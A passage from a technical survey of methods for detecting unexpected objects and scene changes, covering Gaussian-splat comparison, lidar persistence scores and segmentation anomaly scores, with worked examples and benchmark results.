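A system can also compare the stored blobs directly, without rendering them first. GS-Diff, the method in *From Pixels to Primitives*, builds a second reconstruction from the new images and searches it for a counterpart to each old blob, and vice versa. If $d$ is the distance to the best counterpart, divided by a tolerance, the geometric change score is

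$$\delta = 1-e^{-d^2/2}$$

The score is 0.12 at half the tolerance and 0.99 at three times the tolerance. The tolerance grows with the size of the blobs, the typical drift in the scene and the uncertainty about blobs that the cameras saw from few angles. A second score compares colours in a similar way. Allowing for drift is essential. The overlap on PASLCD was 0.11 when the method compared each blob with its nearest neighbour, and 0.644 with all the corrections. The colour tolerance can also hide subtle real changes in colour.

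*GS-Pool* groups the blobs into whole objects before deciding what has changed. SAM2 outlines objects in the photographs, and the software assigns blobs to them. The software then gathers four kinds of evidence about each object: geometry, colour, DINOv3 features and a comparison with the photographs from the other visit. It sets the threshold for a change using objects that seem unchanged, so that on average only one of them would exceed it. Further checks remove some false changes.

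The photographs matter because a reconstruction can lose detail. In one scene, someone had emptied a glass and left it in place. The glass ranked near the middle on geometry and colour, but near the top when the software compared the reconstruction with the photographs.

| Method | What it compares | Overlap on PASLCD |
|---|---|---|
| CYWS-2D | Pairs of pictures | 0.273 |
| MV-3DCD | Renders with photographs, merged over views by fixed rules | 0.478 |
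| O-SCD | Renders with photographs, merged by optimisation | 0.552 |
| GS-Diff | Blobs with blobs | 0.644 |
| LEGO-SCD | Renders with photographs, with evidence models learned from edits | 0.676 |
| GS-Pool | Objects, using blobs and photographs | 0.751 |

The scores in this table come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little. For example, when Zhu and Julier ran O-SCD themselves, it scored 0.492 in its live version and 0.560 with later refinement.

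The tests within *GS-Pool* are better evidence on what to compare, because they change one thing at a time. At least on this benchmark, combining different kinds of evidence and judging whole objects both help. Photographs alone gave an overlap of 0.468, and adding DINOv3 features raised it to 0.590. With a simple average of all four kinds of evidence, judging whole objects instead of single blobs raised the overlap from 0.507 to 0.609.

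The order of the methods can change with the dataset. On CL-Splats, a set of five real scenes with one large change each, a method called PlenoCI scored 0.951, compared with 0.855 for *GS-Pool*. On PASLCD, PlenoCI scored only 0.538. (The CL-Splats comparison is also rough, because each team drew its own correct answers.)

*GS-Pool* has a serious weakness for finding debris. It discards objects with too few blobs, setting the limit at the lower quartile of object sizes in the scene, so it makes no decision about roughly the smallest quarter of objects. It also cannot recover a change that SAM2 fails to outline separately.

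Both *GS-Pool* and GS-Diff need a complete reconstruction of the second visit, so they suit an inspector who compares two surveys in the office. LEGO-SCD needs only the reconstruction from the earlier visit, and it processed 17 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. LEGO-SCD is more relevant for a robot that must react while it drives, despite its lower score.

### Replaced, removed or still there

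A warehouse robot has a harder problem when someone swaps a box for another of the same size. *FOCUS* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps three probabilities for every object in the robot's map: that it is still there, that something similar has replaced it, or that it is gone. The system uses depth to detect a removal. If the map predicts a box 3 m away and the sensor measures 5 m, the box is gone. A replacement leaves the depth almost unchanged, so the system also compares the camera image with a render of the old box.

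The robot may photograph a box a hundred times from nearly the same direction, and one bad render would then look like a hundred pieces of evidence. The system therefore counts $n$ images from one direction as $\sqrt{n}$ images, so a hundred count as ten.

The system sets its alarm threshold by comparing the recording of the first visit with the map made from it. Nothing in the scene has changed between the two, so every difference must be an error.

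In a small simulated warehouse, the system found all 27 replaced objects, with an F1 of 0.84. An earlier system that used geometry and broad object categories scored 0.20. In a larger simulated warehouse, the new system found 56 of 82 replaced objects, with an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.12 for the earlier system. The new system also raised false alarms on visits where nothing had changed, flagging 10.3% of the objects in the small warehouse and 3.2% in the large one. At the lower rate, a robot checking 300 objects would raise about ten false alarms per visit.

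Xu and colleagues also tested the system on recordings from a real warehouse, where people had removed boxes and fences. Its F1 score there, measured by volume, was between 0.75 and 0.85.

These scores don't cover objects that appear in an empty space, which is the most important case for detecting unexpected objects. The system leaves new objects to its mapping software, and the tests counted only replacements and removals.

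### Repeated drives with lidar

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points, so software can compare visits without rendering pictures. If many cars drive the same street, points that appear on every drive probably belong to fixed things such as buildings, while points that appear on only some drives probably belong to movable objects.

You, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels*, turned this idea into a method called MODEST. For a point $q$ in the current scan, the software counts the points within a fixed radius of $q$ on each of $T$ other drives. It divides each count $N_t$ by the total to get shares $P_t$, and calculates how evenly they spread over the drives:

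$$\tau(q)=\frac{-\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_t\log P_t}{\log T}$$

The persistence score $\tau$ is 1 if all the counts are equal and 0 if only one drive has any points near $q$. It is also set to 0 if no drive has any. With five earlier drives, the scores might look like this:

| Point in the current scan | Nearby points on the five earlier drives | Persistence score |
|---|---|---|
| Building wall | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 1 |
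| Car, parked there on three earlier drives | 40, 40, 40, 0, 0 | 0.68 |
| Mattress, already there on the latest drive | 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | 0 |
| Mattress that fell today | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The score tolerates uneven scanning. Counts of 80, 40, 40, 20 and 20 on a wall still give 0.91.

The formula works less well for low objects. With a 30 cm radius, the neighbourhood of a point on top of a 20 cm thick mattress would include road surface. Every earlier drive would have points there, so the mattress would look persistent.

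MODEST next groups neighbouring points with similar scores into clusters, discards the persistent clusters and fits a box around each of the rest. It removes boxes that are underground, floating or unusually large, then trains an ordinary 3D object detector using the remaining boxes as labels. The detector finds more objects than the original boxes contained. These include parked cars that had looked persistent, which it detects because they resemble cars that moved. MODEST trains a new detector on the improved boxes and repeats the process. *HyperMODEST* (2023) builds on this method and tries three ways of using the detector's confidence to filter the boxes.

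Yurong You and colleagues tested MODEST on two public driving datasets, Lyft and nuScenes, using separate areas for training and testing. They describe its detectors as comparable to those trained on human labels. The tests covered ordinary traffic and combined all types of road user into one "mobile" class, so they do not show how well the method finds debris.

The repeated training may make rare objects harder to detect. It works because the network learns patterns that recur in many scenes and ignores inconsistent labels, but a mattress that appears once in the data forms no such pattern. For unexpected objects, the persistence score is probably more useful than the final detector. However, the score is available only on streets that cars have driven several times, while the detector also works on new streets.

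### How comparisons fail

A small error in the estimated camera position produces thin strips of false change along edges. With the camera described earlier, an error of 1 cm shifts a box 2 m away by 5 pixels, and an error of 0.1 degrees in the camera's direction shifts everything by about 2 pixels. Such a shift makes no difference inside a plain surface but looks like a change along the edge of a dark box against a pale wall. Strips around many objects at once therefore suggest that the estimated position is wrong.

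Blending at the edges of blobs causes similar errors even when the position is right. Xu and colleagues therefore ignore the outermost one or two pixels of each object. This would also erase a cable or distant pole only two pixels wide.

Benchmarks can make alignment look easier than it is. PASLCD supplies camera positions calculated from both visits together, so the old cameras shift slightly to fit the new photographs. A robot with a finished reference scene cannot adjust the old cameras this way. When *GS-Pool* kept them fixed, its overlap fell slightly, from 0.751 to 0.727. If a system cannot locate an image, the failure may go unnoticed. The *GS-Pool* tests give such an image an empty change mask, the same result as when the system finds no change.

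Changes in light produce larger patches of false change. *GS-Pool* measured this by comparing pairs of visits to the same unchanged scenes under different lighting. Its own method flagged an average of 1.0% of the pixels, compared with 1.5% for O-SCD and 1.7% for MV-3DCD. Even 1.0% is about eight times the share of the image that obstacles cover in Chan and colleagues' road benchmark. When *GS-Pool* compared two reconstructions made from the same photographs, it flagged only 0.15%, so most of the false change came from differences between the visits.

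*From Pixels to Primitives* argues that merging views suppresses reflections and shadows because they are inconsistent across viewpoints. This makes sense for reflections, which move as the camera moves. But a shadow stays on the same part of the floor throughout a short visit, so the same false change may appear in every view. Comparing geometry should help more with shadows.

Systems differ in how they handle areas that the first visit did not cover, which have no reference for comparison. GS-Diff drops anything that only one visit recorded. LEGO-SCD gives uncovered pixels a change probability of zero, so an object there goes unreported. The warehouse system of Xu and colleagues can instead report false changes. When someone removes a box, the robot sees the side of the neighbouring box for the first time, and the system may flag that neighbour as changed. A safer design would mark these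 areas as "unknown", so that the robot could slow down or use another detector there.

Small changes are also easy to miss. In images where less than 1% of the pixels had changed, LEGO-SCD missed 38% of the changed pixels, compared with 17% where 1% to 5% had changed. It also wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the unchanged pixels. At these rates, in an image where 0.5% of the pixels had changed, wrongly flagged pixels would outnumber correctly flagged ones by nearly two to one.

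### From a change to a hazard

Most changes in a working building are harmless, such as a moved chair or a new poster. GS-Diff scores changes in shape and colour separately, which offers a first way to sort them. The scores can distinguish structural changes, such as a mattress on the road, from changes that are only or mostly on the surface, such as a fresh patch of asphalt. On PASLCD, GS-Diff assigned the right type to 96% of structural pixels and 77% of surface pixels.

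A robot still cannot ignore all surface changes, because an oil spill alters the look of a floor but hardly its shape. Although a missing box usually just leaves more room, removals can also be dangerous, for example when a missing drain cover leaves a hole. A robot cannot tell whether a change is a hazard from a comparison with the past alone, because that depends on what the change is and where the robot is going.

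Comparing two visits cannot reveal an object that was present on both, however low the threshold. Using several earlier visits delays this problem. In the lidar example, a mattress that was there on only the latest of five drives still scores 0, like one that fell today, but once it has been there on all five, it scores 1, like the wall. A system that overwrote its reference with the latest visit would miss the mattress after a single visit.

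## Scoring what a trained segmentation network does not recognise

A car on a street it has never visited can rely only on its segmentation network. The network has to assign a mattress to one of its known classes, but its class scores may show that the mattress fits that class badly. The simplest detectors compute an anomaly score from these class scores without changing the network. Other methods retrain the network with pictures of unfamiliar objects, or replace it with one that classifies whole regions instead of single pixels.

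### Scores from the network's output

Four common anomaly scores use a pixel's logits $z_c$ or the softmax probabilities $p_c$ calculated from them:

- Maximum softmax probability: $1-\max_c p_c$
- Entropy: $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$
- Maximum logit: $-\max_c z_c$
- Energy: $-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$

All four scores rise as the pixel becomes more suspicious. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For the 19 Cityscapes classes, the maximum is 2.94.

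Take a network with only three classes: truck, bus and road.

| Pixel | Logits | Top softmax probability | Entropy | Top logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in plain view | 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 0.004 | 10 | −10.0 |
| Mattress | 4, −4, −5 | 0.9995 | 0.004 | 4 | −4.0 |
| Vehicle halfway between truck and bus | 8, 8, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 8 | −8.7 |

The mattress logits are the truck logits minus 6, so the softmax gives both pixels the same probabilities, and their maximum softmax and entropy scores are identical. The top logit and the energy each differ by 6 between the two pixels, so a threshold between the two values of either score flags only the mattress.

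The third pixel shows a second weakness of the softmax. The network finds strong evidence of a large vehicle but splits the probability between truck and bus. Maximum softmax therefore ranks this ordinary vehicle as far more suspicious than the mattress. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers introduced the maximum logit because of this competition between similar classes.

Energy adds up the evidence for all classes. It lies within $\log K$ of the maximum-logit score, and the two are almost equal when one class dominates, as in the first two rows.

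Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, will get low logits. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding 6 to every logit of a pixel leaves the loss unchanged. Maximum logit and energy scores work to the extent that familiar objects happen to produce stronger responses than unfamiliar ones.

The usual level of the logits also varies between classes. Suppose the top logit is typically 12 for road pixels, with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 for bicycle pixels. A top logit of 6 is then normal for a bicycle but three standard deviations too low for road. Standardised max logits, a method from 2021, corrects for this by subtracting the mean of the predicted class and dividing by its standard deviation:

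$$\frac{\max_c z_c-\mu_{\hat c}}{\sigma_{\hat c}}$$

$\hat c$ is the class with the highest logit. The method also suppresses unreliable values along the borders between classes and smooths the result.

Standardising helps on some data and hurts on other data. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, compare it with maximum softmax on the two test sets of Chan and colleagues' benchmark. Standardising raises AuPRC from 28.0% to 46.8% on RoadAnomaly21, which covers unknown classes, but lowers it from 15.7% to 3.4% on RoadObstacle21, which covers obstacles on the road.

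A more elaborate score, ODIN, divides the logits by a constant (the temperature) to soften the softmax, then changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. This change should raise the probability more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN scored 33.1% on RoadAnomaly21 in tests by Chan and colleagues. In the same tests, an ensemble, which measures uncertainty by combining the predictions of several networks, scored 17.7%, worse than maximum softmax.

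Random scores would get about 14%, the share of anomalous pixels in that test. When maximum softmax is set to detect 95% of those pixels, it also flags 72% of the ordinary ones, which is too many false alarms for a car to brake at each one.

### Distance in feature space

The network computes a pixel's logits from a much longer list of numbers, called features, so two objects can have similar logits but quite different features. The Mahalanobis method therefore measures how far a pixel's features $f$ lie from those of the known classes.

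The software first runs the training images through the network and calculates the mean features $\mu_c$ of each class. It also calculates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$D(f)=\min_c\sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)}$$

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. A pixel that differs from the class mean by 4 has a distance of 4 if the difference is in the first feature, but only 1 if it is in the second, because the second feature often varies that much.

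The method scored 55.0% on the LostAndFound images, well above maximum softmax's 30.1%. On RoadAnomaly21, it scored 20.0%, below maximum softmax and not far above chance. Chan and colleagues attribute the low score to domain shift, as they did with the feature-density method, because both methods rely on statistics from Cityscapes.

Other methods change the features or combine them with the logits. ReAct caps unusually high feature values before the network calculates its logits, which reduces overconfidence. But the cap also changes the values for known objects, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this can lower the accuracy of ordinary segmentation. ViM adds a logit for an artificial "unknown" class, calculated from the part of the features that the training data do not explain.

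### Training with outlier data

A developer can also train the network to be unsure about unfamiliar objects. This requires outlier data, which are images of objects outside the known classes. The training loss has one term for known pixels and one for outlier pixels, each averaged over the pixels of its kind:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\left(-\log p_y\right)_{\text{known}}+\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c\right)_{\text{outlier}}$$

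The first term is low when the correct class $y$ has a high probability. The second is lowest when every class has the same probability, which is also when entropy is highest. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With 19 classes, the loss for an outlier pixel is 2.94 if each class gets a probability of 1/19, but 7.10 if one class gets 99% and the others share the remaining 1% equally. Training therefore makes the network less confident on outliers, and the entropy of its output becomes a much better anomaly score.

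Chan and colleagues tested this method, which they called maximised entropy, in 2021. On RoadAnomaly21, it achieved an AuPRC of 85.5% and an FPR95 of 15%, compared with 28.0% and 72% for maximum softmax. On RoadObstacle21, its AuPRC was 85.1%, compared with 15.7% for maximum softmax.

Training on outlier data did not always give good results. In the same tests, a network that learned an extra "void" class from such data scored 36.8% on RoadAnomaly21 and 9.2% on RoadObstacle21. PEBAL, a 2022 method that trains the network to abstain on outlier pixels, scored 49.1% and 5.0% on the two sets.

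Photographs of real debris on roads are scarce, so developers often make outlier data by cutting objects out of other image collections and pasting them into street scenes. The software records where it pastes each object, so nobody has to label them by hand. An early version from 2018 used objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many later methods use COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. Developers have to leave out COCO's cars and people because those are known classes. They also need to limit the number of pasted objects, since a network trained on pictures that all contain one may learn to predict them everywhere.

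The network may learn to find pasted objects rather than unfamiliar ones. A cut-out horse has an artificial edge, lighting that doesn't match the scene and often an impossible size or position, and any of these is enough to show that it was pasted.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that training with objects from other image collections makes a network react to unusual textures. The network can then miss a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the lane, because these look normal and are only in the wrong place. They therefore moved background objects from Cityscapes onto the road in Cityscapes images, and people removed results that looked physically impossible. This produced over 6,000 training images.

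They tested three sets of training data on RoadAnomaly, an older collection of 60 pictures that supplied part of RoadAnomaly21. Pasted COCO objects alone gave an AuPRC of 89.4%, adding a set of road anomalies raised this to 92.1%, and adding the relocated objects raised it to 94.1%. The last gain fits their argument, but they did not measure results for cones and bins separately, and extra training images of another kind might have helped as much.

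The relocated objects used to train LARAD are also pasted. LARAD scored 98.0% on Fishyscapes Static, which consists of street scenes with pasted objects, but 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the objects are real. Mu and colleagues attribute the lower score to very small obstacles, which is plausible. But PixOOD, which never trains on outliers, scored 93.6% on the same real objects, so LARAD's training on pasted objects may also contribute.

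Schmidt, Körner and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Prior2Former*, arguing that methods that use outlier data do well on current benchmarks partly because the benchmark objects resemble that data. For example, COCO contains ten kinds of animal, and animals are among the anomalies in RoadAnomaly21. A network trained on pasted cows has an advantage in detecting a real cow that it may not have in detecting a mattress.

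### Networks that classify whole regions

The networks described so far classify each pixel separately, so part of a mattress can get a high score and the rest a low one. Their predictions also tend to be uncertain where two objects meet, even if both are familiar. This produces thin false alarms around cars, poles and kerbs.

Mask-based networks, such as Mask2Former (2022), first propose regions and then classify them. Each proposal $i$ consists of two parts. The first is a mask, which gives every pixel $x$ a value $M_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how firmly it belongs to the region. The second is a set of class probabilities $P_i(c)$ for the region as a whole. These include a "no object" class, for proposals that match nothing. The score of class $c$ at a pixel is the sum over all proposals:

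$$S_c(x)=\sum_i P_i(c)\,M_i(x)$$

The network calculates each mask value separately, so the values at a pixel don't have to add up to a fixed total, unlike softmax class probabilities. Every mask can therefore have a low value on the mattress. Alternatively, one mask can cover the mattress, but the network classifies that region as "no object".

Rejected by All (RbA), which Nazir Nayal and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this property. Its anomaly score is what remains after adding up the scores of all the known classes:

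$$\text{RbA}(x)=1-\sum_{c=1}^{K}S_c(x)$$

(Overlapping masks can push the sum above 1, so the software has to limit it in some way.)

Suppose an image has two masks, one with a 95% probability of being road and one with a 90% probability of being a car. For simplicity, we ignore the remaining class probabilities.

| Pixel | Value in road mask | Value in car mask | 1 − highest class score | RbA score |
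|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Border between car and road | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Mattress | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

A score based only on the highest class marks the border pixel as anomalous, because neither road nor car clearly dominates. With a threshold of 0.5, it would produce a false alarm around every car. The RbA score of the border pixel is only 0.07, because road and car together account for nearly all of the probability. The vehicle that could be a truck or a bus also gets a low RbA score, because one mask covers it and the probabilities of the two classes still add up to nearly 1. The mattress scores high because no class on the list accounts for it.

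A pixel network cannot use this score. Its softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so the remainder would be 0 at every pixel, including those on the mattress.

RbA still misses an object if the mask of a known class covers it. If the road mask had a value of 0.9 on the mattress, the score would be only about 0.1. Flat or grey objects are the most likely to be missed this way. The "no object" class is also an imperfect substitute for an "unknown object" class, because the network assigns it to any proposal it doesn't use.

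Mask2Anomaly, also from 2023, changes Mask2Former itself. In the original network, each proposal gathers information mainly from inside its own mask. Mask2Anomaly makes each proposal gather information from the foreground and background separately, so that it can learn from the contrast between them. The network is then trained with outlier data to widen the gap between the scores of known and unknown pixels. Finally, a clean-up step uses the network's map of recognised objects and surfaces to remove false alarms.

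UNO (2024) addresses the problem with the "no object" class. It keeps that class and adds another for the outliers used in training. Its anomaly score is the probability of the outlier class minus the highest probability of any known class. An object can therefore score high because it resembles those outliers, because it resembles no known class, or both.

LARAD adds a small branch to a mask-based network whose original part stays fixed during training. The original part first produces a rough map of suspicious areas. The branch then outlines the anomalies using new proposals that draw information only from those areas.

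The scores have risen a long way since 2021. The newer results here come from the comparison by Mu and colleagues.

| Method | Trained with outlier data? | RoadAnomaly21: AuPRC | RoadAnomaly21: FPR95 | RoadObstacle21: AuPRC | RoadObstacle21: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 20.0% | 87.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Maximum softmax | No | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| PixOOD | No | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
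| Maximised entropy | Yes | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 88.7% | 14.6% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| RbA | Yes | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| UNO | Yes | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| LARAD | Yes | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.1% |

The difference between UNO and LARAD on RoadAnomaly21 is too small to matter on 100 images, and UNO does better on obstacles. At an FPR95 of 2.5%, the detector still wrongly flags about 19,000 pixels in an average 1280 by 720 image from RoadAnomaly21, while correctly flagging about 121,000.

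A detector's ranking can depend heavily on the test. PixOOD, which models the features of the large pretrained network DINOv2, scored 96.4% on RoadAnomaly, ahead of LARAD. It scored only 68.9% on RoadAnomaly21, which shares about 30 images with the older set. Different versions of the method may explain part of the gap, but one such score is a poor basis for choosing a detector.

Mask-based networks still raise false alarms on ordinary background. He and colleagues found that clouds or unusual colours can make sky and trees look anomalous to Mask2Anomaly. They tried to correct this by aligning the network's features with descriptions of the known classes from CLIP, a vision-language model. The example pictures look cleaner, but the scores on RoadAnomaly barely changed. AuPRC fell from 79.7% to 79.2%, and FPR95 from 13.2% to 12.9%. LARAD also flagged distant mountains and a carriage that were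 not labelled as anomalies.

### Prior2Former: counting evidence

Prior2Former is a mask-based network that uses no outlier data. It relies on evidential learning, a family of methods in which a network estimates both an answer and the amount of evidence for it.

For each pixel and mask, Prior2Former predicts two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They act like counts of evidence that the pixel does or does not belong to the mask, and together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible values of the membership probability. The average of that curve is the mask value, and the uncertainty rises as the total evidence falls:

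$$M=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad U_{\text{evidence}}=-(\alpha+\beta)$$

A pixel with $\alpha=50$ and $\beta=50$ and a pixel with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$ both have a mask value of 0.5. The network has plenty of evidence both for and against the mask at the first pixel, as it might at a familiar border, and almost none at the second, but an ordinary mask network would output 0.5 for both.

During training, the software calculates the loss for each mask on a sample of pixels. It uses this uncertainty to select 75% of the sample from the places with the least evidence, and selects the rest at random.

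To score a pixel, the software discards the "no object" masks and picks the remaining mask with the largest $\alpha$. It then multiplies the pixel's mask value by the probability of the region's most likely class, $p_C$:

$$U=-\,p_C\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A pixel of asphalt might have $\alpha=80$ and $\beta=2$ in a mask that is 98% likely to be road, which gives a score of −0.96. A pixel on the mattress might have $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=9$ in its best mask, with a class probability of 90%. Its score is −0.23, which is higher and so more suspicious.

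This final score doesn't directly include the total evidence, so the two pixels with a mask value of 0.5 get the same score if they have the same class probability. Evidence affects the result through training and the choice of mask. Prior2Former therefore makes less use of the distinction between conflicting and missing evidence than its design might suggest.

Schmidt and colleagues compared Prior2Former with versions of RbA, Mask2Anomaly and other methods trained without outlier data, all with the same moderately sized backbone (the part of the network that extracts features). Prior2Former had the best balance of AuPRC and false alarms on three public validation sets. On the ten RoadAnomaly21 validation images, its AuPRC was 58.6% and its FPR95 was 46.3%. With so few images, these figures are rough and cannot be ranked against the test results in the table above.

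In ablation tests, which removed one part at a time, AuPRC on those images fell to 47.2% without the evidence-based sampling and to 40.5% with the "no object" masks kept.

Prior2Former is much less accurate than methods that use outlier data or extra models when the task is to outline each unknown object separately. On one benchmark for this task, its average precision was 3.2%, compared with 13.7% for Mask2Anomaly, which uses outlier data, and 25.2% for UGainS, which also uses a large pretrained model to draw the outlines. The only other listed method that uses neither scored 0.2%.

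### Choosing a score and a training method

Comparing one method with and without outlier data gives the best estimate of how much that data helps. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists both versions of RbA, with figures that match those published for the RoadAnomaly set. Outlier data raised AuPRC from 78.5% to 85.4% and lowered FPR95 from 11.8% to 6.9%. The drop in FPR95 is more useful because it removes about four in ten false alarms at the same recall.

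This gain is much smaller than the 2021 increase from 28.0% to 85.5%. On the same RoadAnomaly set, *OoDDINO* reports 22.4% for maximum softmax on an older network. Most of the improvement from 22.4% to RbA's 85.4% therefore came without outlier data, probably from the region-based design and stronger backbones. A developer with an old pixel network may gain more by replacing the network than by collecting outliers.

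Retraining can make the network less accurate on the classes it already knows. Zhao and colleagues describe this loss as measurable but marginal for maximised entropy, and slight for DenseHybrid, another method that uses outlier data. They still consider any loss a concern in a car. A small average loss could hide a larger one for a rare class such as bicycles, so developers should check the accuracy of every class before and after retraining.

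Freezing the original network avoids this drawback. RPL, a method from 2023, adds a separate module to a frozen network and trains only that module. LARAD follows the same principle. The two outputs can then conflict. If the original network labels a patch as road while the module flags it as an obstacle, the developer has to decide which output the car should follow. When the patch is in the car's lane, it is safer to treat it as an obstacle until another sensor has checked it.

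A threshold can also harm known classes even without retraining. Schmidt and colleagues ran Prior2Former on ordinary Cityscapes images and used a threshold to relabel uncertain areas as unknown. Panoptic quality, which measures how well a network finds and outlines both objects and surfaces, fell from 59.4% to 45.3%. The network outlined the regions it still recognised as well as before, but it recognised fewer regions because the threshold had relabelled correct predictions as unknown. Keeping the original labels and storing the anomaly map separately would avoid that loss.

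Adding a score to a network after training is sometimes enough. Maximum logit and energy need only the network's logits, so a car maker can use them on a network bought from a supplier without seeing inside it, as long as the supplier provides the logits. Softmax probabilities are not enough, because they do not preserve the logits' overall level. Mahalanobis distance needs the network's features and the training data.

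With a pixel network, these scores are good enough for selecting recordings for people to review later, where a false alarm wastes a few seconds. The results on RoadAnomaly21 are too poor for using the scores to trigger braking. The scores may do better on a fixed route that closely resembles the training data, and a developer can test this by placing objects along the route.

An added score is more attractive when the network is mask-based. Maskomaly (2023) leaves a trained mask network unchanged and sorts through the masks it produces. It scored 93.4% on RoadAnomaly21, higher than RbA with outlier data. But according to the Prior2Former paper, Maskomaly still needed outlier data for tuning, and its reported score on RoadAnomaly is only 73% or 81%, depending on the paper. It makes sense to start with a mask-based network and a rejection score, then measure the false alarms on local roads.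 If there are too many, a separate branch can be trained with outlier data while the original network stays frozen. The final test should use objects that look nothing like the outliers, since training may not have prepared the system for them.

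## Modelling the normal scene and flagging departures from it

A detector can also model what an ordinary street looks like and measure how far each new image departs from that model. Early versions generate an image of the scene as it should look and compare it with the photograph. Newer ones compare features from large pretrained networks instead. In principle, neither kind needs examples of unexpected objects, although several recent methods use them.

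### Redrawing the image from its labels

One way to redraw a scene is to train a network to compress ordinary street images and restore them, in the hope that it will restore a mattress badly. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, found that such networks tend to restore everything, unexpected objects included, at slightly lower quality. They therefore let only the class labels through:

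1. A segmentation network assigns a known class to every pixel.
2. A generator, trained to turn label maps into street photographs, draws an image from the labels alone.
3. A discrepancy network compares the photograph with the drawing and the labels, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

If the segmentation network labels the mattress as road, the generator draws asphalt in its place. If the network labels it as a car, the generator draws something like a car, which doesn't match the mattress either.

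The discrepancy network has to learn which differences between the two images matter. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because labels don't record colour or texture and a red car may come back blue. To create training examples, the software takes a correctly labelled Cityscapes image, changes the label of a random object, for instance from person to bus, and redraws the scene from the altered labels. The network learns to mark the relabelled objects, so its training needs no examples of unexpected objects.

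Such training could teach the network to flag every person and vehicle. Lis and colleagues tested for this on a street scene with pedestrians. The network flagged people that a weaker segmentation network had mislabelled, but flagged nobody when a better one had labelled them correctly.

The method beat two uncertainty scores and a road-texture autoencoder on LostAndFound and on the 60 web photographs that became RoadAnomaly. A version that compared the photograph only with the labels was less accurate but still competitive. Some of the benefit therefore comes from checking whether the labels fit the photograph, which doesn't require a drawing.

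The method misses objects that resemble the class they are assigned to. In the published failures, the segmentation network labelled animals as people and a load of hay as vegetation. Lis and colleagues point out that these obstacles still appear in the label map. An animal labelled as a person does, but a flat grey object labelled as road could be missing from the map and look much like the asphalt the method draws. The method also flagged an unusual fence and a dark sky.

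SynBoost, from 2021, combines redrawn images with uncertainty scores. According to He and colleagues, its AuPRC was 56.4% on RoadAnomaly21 and 71.3% on RoadObstacle21, compared with about 85% on both for maximised entropy, which dates from the same year. (*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* lists 76.4% for the original 2019 method on RoadAnomaly. This is hard to reconcile with the 41.8% it lists there for SynBoost.)

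### Erasing and refilling the road

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), also by Krzysztof Lis and colleagues, redraws only the road. The software erases a patch of road and fills the gap using the surrounding picture instead of labels. Empty asphalt looks much the same afterwards, but a mattress inside the patch is replaced by asphalt. Comparing the original image with the redrawn one doesn't involve classes, so it can also reveal a fallen tree.

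The refill may not reproduce lane markings and fine texture correctly, which would cause false alarms. If the mattress extends to the edge of the patch, the refill may copy part of it back in. The method therefore also uses a discrepancy network, trained to separate significant differences from such artefacts.

*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) lists results for both approaches on the LostAndFound part of the 2021 benchmark. Road inpainting had an AuPRC of 82.9% and an FPR95 of 35.8%, compared with 81.7% and 4.6% for SynBoost. Inpainting ranked most obstacle pixels near the top, but a few scored so low that catching 95% of all obstacle pixels meant flagging more than a third of the ordinary ones.

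### Comparing with stored features

A detector doesn't have to draw asphalt to check whether a patch looks like asphalt. It can store features from ordinary street images and compare new features with them. The anomaly score of a feature vector $f$ can then be one minus its average similarity to the $k$ most similar stored vectors, $N_k(f)$:

$$s(f)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r\in N_k(f)}\cos(f,r)$$

The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. If the three nearest neighbours of an asphalt patch have similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, its score is 0.07. A mattress patch with 0.55, 0.50 and 0.48 scores 0.49.

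The Mahalanobis method has one mean per class, while a memory can hold dry asphalt, wet asphalt and cobbles as separate examples. The memory method therefore gives a high anomaly score to a patch that lies between these examples and is unlike any real road, even if the patch is close to the class mean.

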